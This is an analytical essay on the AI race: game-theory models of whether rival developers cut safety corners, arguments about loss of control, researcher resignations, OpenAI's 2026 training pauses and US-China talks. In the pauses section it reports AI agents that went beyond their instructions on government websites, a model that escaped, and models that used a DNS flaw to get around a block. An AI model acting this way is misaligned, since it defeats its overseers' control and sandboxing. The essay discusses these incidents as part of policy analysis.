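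The timing matters in another way. In a second version of the model, the countries choose a pace and keep to it year after year until AGI arrives, and they earn money from weaker AI in the meantime. Let p be the chance that AGI does *not* arrive in a given year, C what a country earns each year if both are careful, and F what it earns by accelerating alone. Care is then stable if

((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

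With a shared cost of 10, the expression in square brackets equals 8. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a country has to gain about 0.9 more per year from being careful than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to gain 8 more per year. An agreement therefore gets harder to keep as AGI gets closer.

An agreement to develop AGI carefully may be hard to keep from the start, because it isn't obvious that a careful country would gain more than one that rushes ahead. It can help if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, because a country that cheats must then weigh a brief advantage against years in which both race. When AGI is likely to be far away, this threat can keep both countries careful, as long as each gains more when both are careful than when both race. But the threat works only if they can detect cheating. *Equilibrium Strategies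 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to models of this kind could create conditions for cooperation.

The RAND model assumes that one of the two countries will build AGI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post, examines when two sides could agree not to build superintelligence at all. It responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but on the view Ash criticises, building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. He says the logic of deterrence would therefore fail unless p(doom) were well above 50%.

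The post compares a pause, which it values at 0, with the gamble of building alone. Let W be the value of winning, D the badness of doom and q its probability. Building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when

q > W / (W + D)

If doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, as Ash says. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Above the threshold, neither side wants to break a pause if it is sure the other is keeping it.

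The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because nobody loses while both sides are pausing. Losing matters only to a side that suspects the other of cheating. The result depends heavily on whose values are used. A commenter points out that a leader who expects superintelligence to save them from ageing and death might think winning is worth an enormous risk. That leader could face a prisoner's dilemma even at a level of risk that most of the public would find appalling.

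### Whether racing serves the racer

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept much of the national-interest case for racing but argue that racing would still be bad for the country that did it. They start with made-up payoffs that represent the case for racing, then change them as their argument proceeds. The table shows the payoffs for one country.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | It alone holds back | Both race |
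|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than that assumes | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first change makes a race worse for everyone, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by racing whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). The second removes the temptation to race alone by making the result equal to that of holding back together. Only the last change makes the game a clear stag hunt, and it assumes that the countries hold back and also work together on things such as safety research and checking each other's compliance. Two hostile countries that just happened to be moving slowly might not get the benefits of that cooperation.

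But the table also understates part of their case. If a country that races alone makes a catastrophe more likely, its payoff of 4 should fall for that reason too. In the example with two developers, a single racer tripled the risk.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters, so the table can't show how much trust a country would need. They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country that races gives its rival a reason to do the same. A government that races because it assumes a race is inevitable could therefore prompt its rival to join in.

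Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the beliefs that motivate racing and reach a similar conclusion. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first, a state that sees its rival about to win has a strong reason to attack. They argue that a race would also make loss of control more likely and undermine liberal democracy. They call the situation a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Their argument is strongest against people who expect superintelligence to be overwhelmingly powerful. Someone who expects a more ordinary technology has less reason both to race and to fear a war over it.

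### The finish line

In most of these models, whoever finishes first wins a large prize. That makes sense if AI beyond some point lets its owner dominate everyone else, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. But the advantage may depend on the size of the lead. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, an AI at level 30 might defeat a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

A large lead could be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, while protection against the most determined state attackers requires level 5. A rival could steal a model's weights, train its own model on the leader's outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres. These threats make dominance less likely, but an intelligence explosion might still open up a decisive gap before anyone could respond.

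If there is no finish line, coming second is less disastrous, which makes the example more like a stag hunt. But companies would still compete for customers and investors, and they could keep cutting corners for decades because no one would ever win. Theft makes leading less valuable, but it also gives more developers access to dangerous systems, and in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, having more competitors increases the risk.

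### Whether the winner stays in control

Winning a race to build general AI benefits the winner only if it can control what it has built. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists three dangers for a country that races: its rival may overtake it, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI. Past arms races involved the first two dangers, but the third is new and means there may be no winner.

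In the example with two developers, suppose a developer that races alone and avoids catastrophe at first could still lose control of its AI later, with the same catastrophic result for everyone. If losing the race is worth 0.3, racing alone stops being better than both developers being careful once the chance of this later loss of control exceeds about 27%. People who defend racing because AI will be immensely powerful therefore need some confidence that a rushed developer could control it.

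Solving alignment would not be enough to give them that confidence, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, because it deals with only one of the five dangers they list. The others are misuse by whoever controls the AI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that eventually causes society to collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI that does what its users ask. An AI that obeys its owner perfectly could make misuse worse. Aligned AI might help with the other three dangers, but laws and treaties take time to negotiate, and a race leaves less time to do so.

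### Whether safety slows developers down

Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety work always holds a developer back, because their model subtracts a team's safety level, s, from its capability, c. But some safety work also helps a developer compete. Using people's ratings to train a model to follow instructions makes it both easier to control and easier to sell, so competition encourages that kind of work. Safety and competition conflict more over precautions that customers don't notice, such as months of testing for rare failures or a decision not to release a finished model.

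Carelessness can also slow a developer down. Abraham and colleagues mention that minor accidents could stall the country that rushed by causing a public backlash. If this happened often enough, the careful country would be more likely to come first, and the temptation to accelerate would disappear. They think this is unlikely, but even a smaller effect would weaken the incentive to race.

A stronger argument for racing is that faster progress helps safety research. It gives researchers more capable systems to study, and those systems can do some of the research. Lessons from weak models may not apply to strong ones, so a long delay could achieve little.

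Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before the next one replaces it. Faster progress gives researchers better tools sooner, but no extra time to use them before more dangerous AI arrives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of tests that show when a system is too dangerous to develop further, and these are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

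This reply is convincing if safety research needs calendar time, for example to run long experiments or get regulators to act. It is weaker if safety research is limited mainly by skilled labour and AI can supply that labour quickly. Even then, a developer in a close race has a reason to use most of its AI labour to make the next model more capable.

### What rivals can see

Armstrong and colleagues find that information about rivals' progress raises the risk, because knowing that a rival is only slightly behind encourages a developer to cut corners. Abraham and colleagues say that countries need information to cooperate, but they mean information about whether rivals are keeping their safety commitments, which makes it easier for a developer to keep its own. Inspectors would ideally reveal whether a company is keeping its commitments without revealing how advanced it is, but this is hard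 because a close look at its safety tests also shows what its models can do.

Tan expects the effects of verification to change over time. If inspectors confirm that a rival is years from AGI, the leader can slow down and work on safety. When both are close to AGI, the developer that is behind learns from the same inspections that it is about to lose everything, and it may rush out an unsafe system. He therefore wants to combine verification with a shared prize, so that the loser has a reason to wait.

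AI is also harder to measure than older weapons. Rendall and colleagues point out that planes and missiles can be counted, whereas tests of AI are imprecise and often misleading. Two countries could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead, or each fear that it was falling behind. A country can see a rival's large data centres, but not a software improvement that makes a smaller one just as useful.

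Trust is even harder with more than two developers. If a developer is 95% sure that each of three rivals is being careful, and thinks they decide independently, it can be only 86% sure that all three are. That is below the 89% needed in the stag hunt with two developers, though a game with four would have its own threshold.

Countries that can't trust each other might use threats instead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that rivals deter one another by being ready to sabotage any project that nears superintelligence, with cyberattacks first and missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could gain time, but they are unsure whether it would make the world safer overall. If data centres became hard to hack, only missiles would be left, and a country might fire them because it wrongly believed its rival was secretly training a dangerous system.

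Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a country would start such a war. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and many of their officials regard superintelligence as science fiction, so they are unlikely to risk a nuclear exchange to prevent its development. The same disbelief could lead them to ignore the danger of losing control of AI. But officials might change their minds if they saw clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, which is when an attack would be most tempting.

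## How much of the danger comes from the race

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a company with no rivals would kill everyone if it built a superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, gives competition a much larger role. "That's the reason we are in trouble," he says of competition in a talk quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*. If he is right, governments could remove much of the danger by making every company slow down. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, slowing down would only delay the disaster unless companies used the time to find a different method.

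### Five positions

People who think the race is the main danger argue that safety work takes time and that competition takes that time away. Bengio says even a well-meaning company faces this problem, because a company that won't do what its rivals do will disappear. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), he complains that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race to make those products more powerful.

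Yudkowsky and Soares think the main danger is the technology itself, because no test can safely show what an AI will do once it is able to defeat humanity. A company without rivals could test for ten years instead of ten weeks and still learn little about what the AI would do then. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board and safety committee in September, expects people to "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence they build without more robust alignment, Axios reported. He doesn't mention rivals in that prediction, but it allows for the possibility that alignment could become robust enough with time.

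Newport thinks superintelligence is out of reach and that the harm comes from believing in a race to build it. He argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on building it first care less about the damage they do on the way. He compares OpenAI's July hacking test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He considers whether OpenAI just wanted a good score before selling shares to the public, but conversations with people connected to the companies have convinced him that futurist ideas explain more of the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

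A fourth group accepts that racing is dangerous but thinks losing would be worse, so it wants careful developers, or democracies, to stay ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic has therefore tried to succeed commercially while building carefully, so that other companies have to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". This argument is strongest if somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone else does, because then the only open question is who builds it.

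The remaining position is that people exaggerate the race, and that the exaggeration helps those who gain from the race. A 2023 editorial in Nature, which the AI Now Institute quotes, argued that talk of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to control it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, makes the complaint more harshly, calling existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Trent says that when Amodei asks the industry to slow "the frontier", the word "functions like a moat", protecting the companies already in front.

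### Removing the rivals, or removing superintelligence

The five positions lead to different expectations about two hypothetical worlds. One has the same technology but only one developer. In the other, the rivals remain but nobody has any prospect of building superintelligence.

| Where the danger lies | One developer, same technology | Same rivals, no superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| In the race | Much safer, because the developer can wait | Companies still cut corners, but the results are survivable |
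| In the technology | Almost as dangerous | The risk of extinction is gone |
| In belief in a race | Calmer, since there is nobody to beat | No safer until companies stop believing |
| In the wrong developer winning | Depends on which developer is left | Coming second is tolerable |
| In exaggeration by those who profit | Little change, since investors still want growth | Little change, since talk of a race still raises money |

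The world without superintelligence is easier to judge because other industries already resemble it. In 2011 Boeing decided to update its 737 rather than design a new aircraft, because Airbus was winning orders with a more efficient rival. Two crashes of the updated plane, the 737 MAX, killed 346 people before regulators around the world grounded it. A congressional inquiry later found that pressure to compete had contributed to the failures behind the crashes. A race to build an ordinary product can kill people, but it leaves others alive who can stop the harm.

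Competition between AI companies can't cause extinction unless they can build something capable of causing it. That supports Yudkowsky and Soares, but it doesn't count against Bengio, who fears the race because of what the companies are racing to build. Newport would say that we already live in a world where they can't build such a thing, and that the companies haven't noticed. Testing his view would require the companies to stop believing in superintelligence. If they then behaved responsibly, he would be right that the belief had made them reckless. If they were just as reckless as before, the cause would be ordinary commercial pressure.

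The world with one developer is harder to predict, because rivals aren't the only reason to hurry. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. A person with that experience might want to move fast even without competitors. Investors waiting for a return or scientists who love the work might too.

The American atomic bomb project is a rough test of whether work slows when a rival drops out. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He left at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up, but almost none of his colleagues followed him. The United States was still at war with Japan, so they had other reasons to continue. Even so, Germany's withdrawal did little to slow a project that had begun out of fear of a German bomb.

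If a developer with no rivals hurried anyway, that would support the view that people exaggerate how much of the danger comes from the race. If it waited, the danger would fall only if waiting helps. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to halt development, so they agree that more time is valuable, but they doubt that the extra months or years an unhurried company would normally take could be enough. The argument that a careful developer should stay ahead of its rivals also depends on which developer is left. It is stronger if a careful developer would be much safer than a careless one, but not if both would fail.

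The earlier example with two developers shows why nobody can give a single figure for the race's share of the danger. The chance of catastrophe was 20% if both raced and 5% if both were careful. Suppose a lone developer would be as safe as two careful ones, and a world without superintelligence would have no such risk. Removing the race would then cut the risk by 15 percentage points, and removing superintelligence would cut it by all 20. These reductions add up to more than 20 points because the 15 that depend on both the race and superintelligence are counted twice.

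Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the 5%. Someone who puts the risk at 95% with a race and 90% without one also thinks racing raises the risk, but only by 5 points. Their dispute with Bengio is therefore mostly about how likely an unhurried developer is to fail, and nobody has yet seen an unhurried developer try to build general AI.

### Why some researchers left and others stayed

In the autumn of 2026, several people who had worked at the leading companies explained their decisions. Their accounts are evidence about whether the companies are hurrying because of their rivals.

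Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called their safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. Coxon said that researchers see the hazards clearly but continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

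*AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Coxon also said Anthropic was racing to build general AI first because it believed it was the only responsible lab. Coxon thinks this stay-ahead argument made the company behave worse.

He can reliably report what his former colleagues say, but he can't show what they would do if the competitor disappeared. People may blame a rival for something they want to do anyway, and Bengio's account of his own career is a reason to be wary of this. No rival forced him to, but in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he says that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

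Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and that the company wasn't clearly on track to have one.

Hubinger's statement fits the view that the technology is the main danger, since a company without rivals would need a plan too. It also fits Bengio's view if Anthropic lacks the time to make one. Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger, yet one left and the other stayed. A researcher's choice therefore also depends on whether they think their employer, or their own job, makes the outcome better.

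Axios reported that some readers saw Hubinger's post as "fear marketing" because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. A warning that a product could kill everyone implies that the product is powerful, but a company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to add that it has no plan for controlling the product. Anthropic may have benefited from the attention without anyone intending it to.

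On 11 September Joe Benton, who says he managed Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves), explained why he had left the company two weeks earlier. He said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety" and that one of them could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". The New Indian Express' *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wants to inform the public and help develop safeguards from outside. His complaint is partly about secrecy, which would still be a problem if there were only one company and no race.

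David Robinson criticised how OpenAI works day to day. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches and resigned after three and a half years there. In an essay in The Atlantic, he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wants the rigour of a nuclear plant and thinks rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care.

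Robinson objects in particular to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. He says this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

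His evidence partly supports Bengio. A company with no rivals would lose less by delaying a launch, but it could still prefer to learn by trial and error because that is cheaper and faster. LeCun would add that aircraft became safe this way. Robinson answers that each error is becoming more damaging.

Bengio asked people who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He accepts that they have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He would like some of them to join groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

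The obvious reply is that if careful people leave, careless ones will make the decisions. This is the stay-ahead argument applied to a single workplace. It is fair for someone who can stop a launch, but much weaker for someone who mainly helps the next model come out sooner. Bengio also has an interest in people leaving, since LawZero needs staff.

These accounts come from a few people, and those who resign in public are likely to be the most worried. But Coxon and Robinson did different jobs and both describe pressure to move fast, which makes it hard to believe that the race is only a story for investors. Their accounts don't show how much safer the companies would be without the race.

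### OpenAI's two pauses

Companies' actions are better evidence than what people say about their motives, because companies give something up when they stop training. In 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its training twice. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped. ABC News published *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) the same day.

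OpenAI announced another pause in training in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the earlier pause to July and links the new one to agents that had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. In one case, agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) instead attributes the pause to experimental models that had used a flaw in DNS, the internet's address system, to get around a block and reach outside services.

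The pauses refute the strongest version of premise 5, in which competition makes it impossible for a leading company to stop. They are weak evidence against a milder version. By Radar Digital's count, the September pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a rival that kept working would have gained

2^(11/110) ≈ 1.07

or about 7%. A company can afford to lose that much. OpenAI had also just suffered an embarrassing failure, so part of the cost of continuing would have been to its reputation. Before it resumed, it tightened security and barred its training from the internet, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. These were repairs to a known fault. A better test would be a company that waited for months, with a rival close behind, because it couldn't show that its next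 model was safe.

There is little sign that rivals slowed down in response. Condon's report mentions no other company that stopped training, although it says the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that leaders of some of the largest AI companies backed the idea in mid-September, after Amodei's essay. Trent says that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all agreed with Amodei within hours. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before from August to October, a period that includes the weeks around the essay. Amodei had asked for a slower pace, not a halt, and his company may need time to change course, but so far the agreement is mostly verbal.

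That is roughly what the stag hunt predicts. Every developer welcomes a slowdown but waits for proof that the others will join before starting one. However, a company that meant to keep racing would also say it welcomed a slowdown, because the statement is easy to make and might persuade a rival to ease off.

### Washington and Beijing

The US government's position is closest to the stay-ahead argument. After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September, Donald Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because "we're leading China by a lot", and that it would keep its lead. According to Condon, he thinks fears about AI are overblown. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that when asked about regulating advanced AI, Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail.

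A large lead is a strange reason not to slow down. A few months of extra testing could lose the United States first place if it were only weeks ahead, but with a large lead it could do the testing and stay in front. In the race models, the leader can be more careful when its lead is bigger. Trump's remark makes sense if he thinks extra care has no benefit, or that the lead would vanish quickly, but then his argument depends on one of those claims rather than on the lead.

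Xi's public call for AI to remain "under human control" commits China to nothing measurable, though it sounds more cautious. A country that is behind also gains more when everyone slows down, which gives Americans a reason to distrust such appeals even if Xi is sincere.

The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for handling incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese version, quoted beside the American one in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI".

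Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw both a shared risk and continuing competition between the two countries.

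An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack by the other. That would make a war less likely, which matters under all five positions, but the channel doesn't limit how fast anyone builds AI. Neither government has accepted that the race itself is the main danger or acts as if a lone developer would fail.

### What each position asks for

If the technology is the main danger, the remedy is an enforced halt, such as the ban on superintelligence proposed by US senator Bernie Sanders. A pledge between companies wouldn't be enough, because a single developer anywhere could cause the disaster. The main objection is that this view treats the outcome as nearly fixed once somebody starts to build. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a set probability of disaster. He argues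 that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This is a good criticism, because Yudkowsky and Soares deny that even careful developers could yet make things safe. Amodei needs to show that they could, and not just that carelessness can make things worse, which both sides accept.

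If the race is the main danger, developers and governments should negotiate a slowdown. Amodei came to support one after concluding that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Trent reports his warning that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like July's could take over the internet and do "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Amodei's second essay proposes principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz lists as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and slower progress at the frontier.

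In October more than 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). In their letter, they also asked for AI breaches to be made public, which would help reduce the secrecy that worries Benton.

The main objection to a slowdown is that nobody may keep to it. Bengio himself cites the United States' 1946 offer to put atomic weapons under international control, which failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. He thinks the companies still have a choice, and he rejects the excuse that each must win because only it would use AI morally. Even a slowdown that everyone keeps to can achieve little if developers spend the extra time on better products instead of on alignment.

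Newport's position leads him to support stricter testing and outside intervention. He wants companies to build useful products and follow common-sense safety procedures, but he no longer expects them to do so without pressure. He doesn't want anyone to abandon AI research or cede the lead to China. He argues that slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would affect only research that depends on very large LLMs, and that many impressive systems, such as those that drive cars or study proteins, have little to do with LLMs.

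The main objection to Newport is that he may have the cause wrong, since the configuration error behind Anthropic's four break-ins looks more like ordinary carelessness than zeal for superintelligence. He could also be right that belief in superintelligence causes recklessness but wrong that the belief is false. In that case, the recklessness he describes becomes far more dangerous, and keeping test agents offline won't be enough. Stricter testing is worth having on any of the five positions, because it would have prevented much of what happened in July, but it is least adequate if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

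People who want careful developers to stay ahead need them to speed up, or at least to slow down less than their rivals. The main objection is that almost every developer thinks it is the careful one. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google to develop AI safely. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI over worries of their own and founded Anthropic in 2021. Each new company may have been more careful than the one it distrusted, but each added another competitor to the race. The case for staying ahead could still justify keeping an existing lead if the leader uses it to improve safety. Unlike Trump, Amodei has moved in that direction.

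Those who think people exaggerate the race want governments to rely less on what the companies say and to give more weight to outsiders and to harms that are already happening. Amba Kak, a director of the AI Now Institute, has said that open letters by industry leaders draw boundaries around "who counts as an expert". That is a good reason for outsiders to write the rules and check the companies' claims, but not for dismissing the danger, since a warning can be true even if the companies profit from it.

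The accusation is also hard to test because critics have used it in opposite ways. The Nature editorial said that talk of doom weakens the case for regulation, while Trent suspects Anthropic of using the same talk to shape regulation in its favour. Both may be right about different years or different rules. But if companies seem to gain whether or not the government regulates them, critics need to say which rules would go against the companies' interests. One such rule might give an independent body the power to delay a launch, since a company that wanted only publicity would have little reason to accept it.
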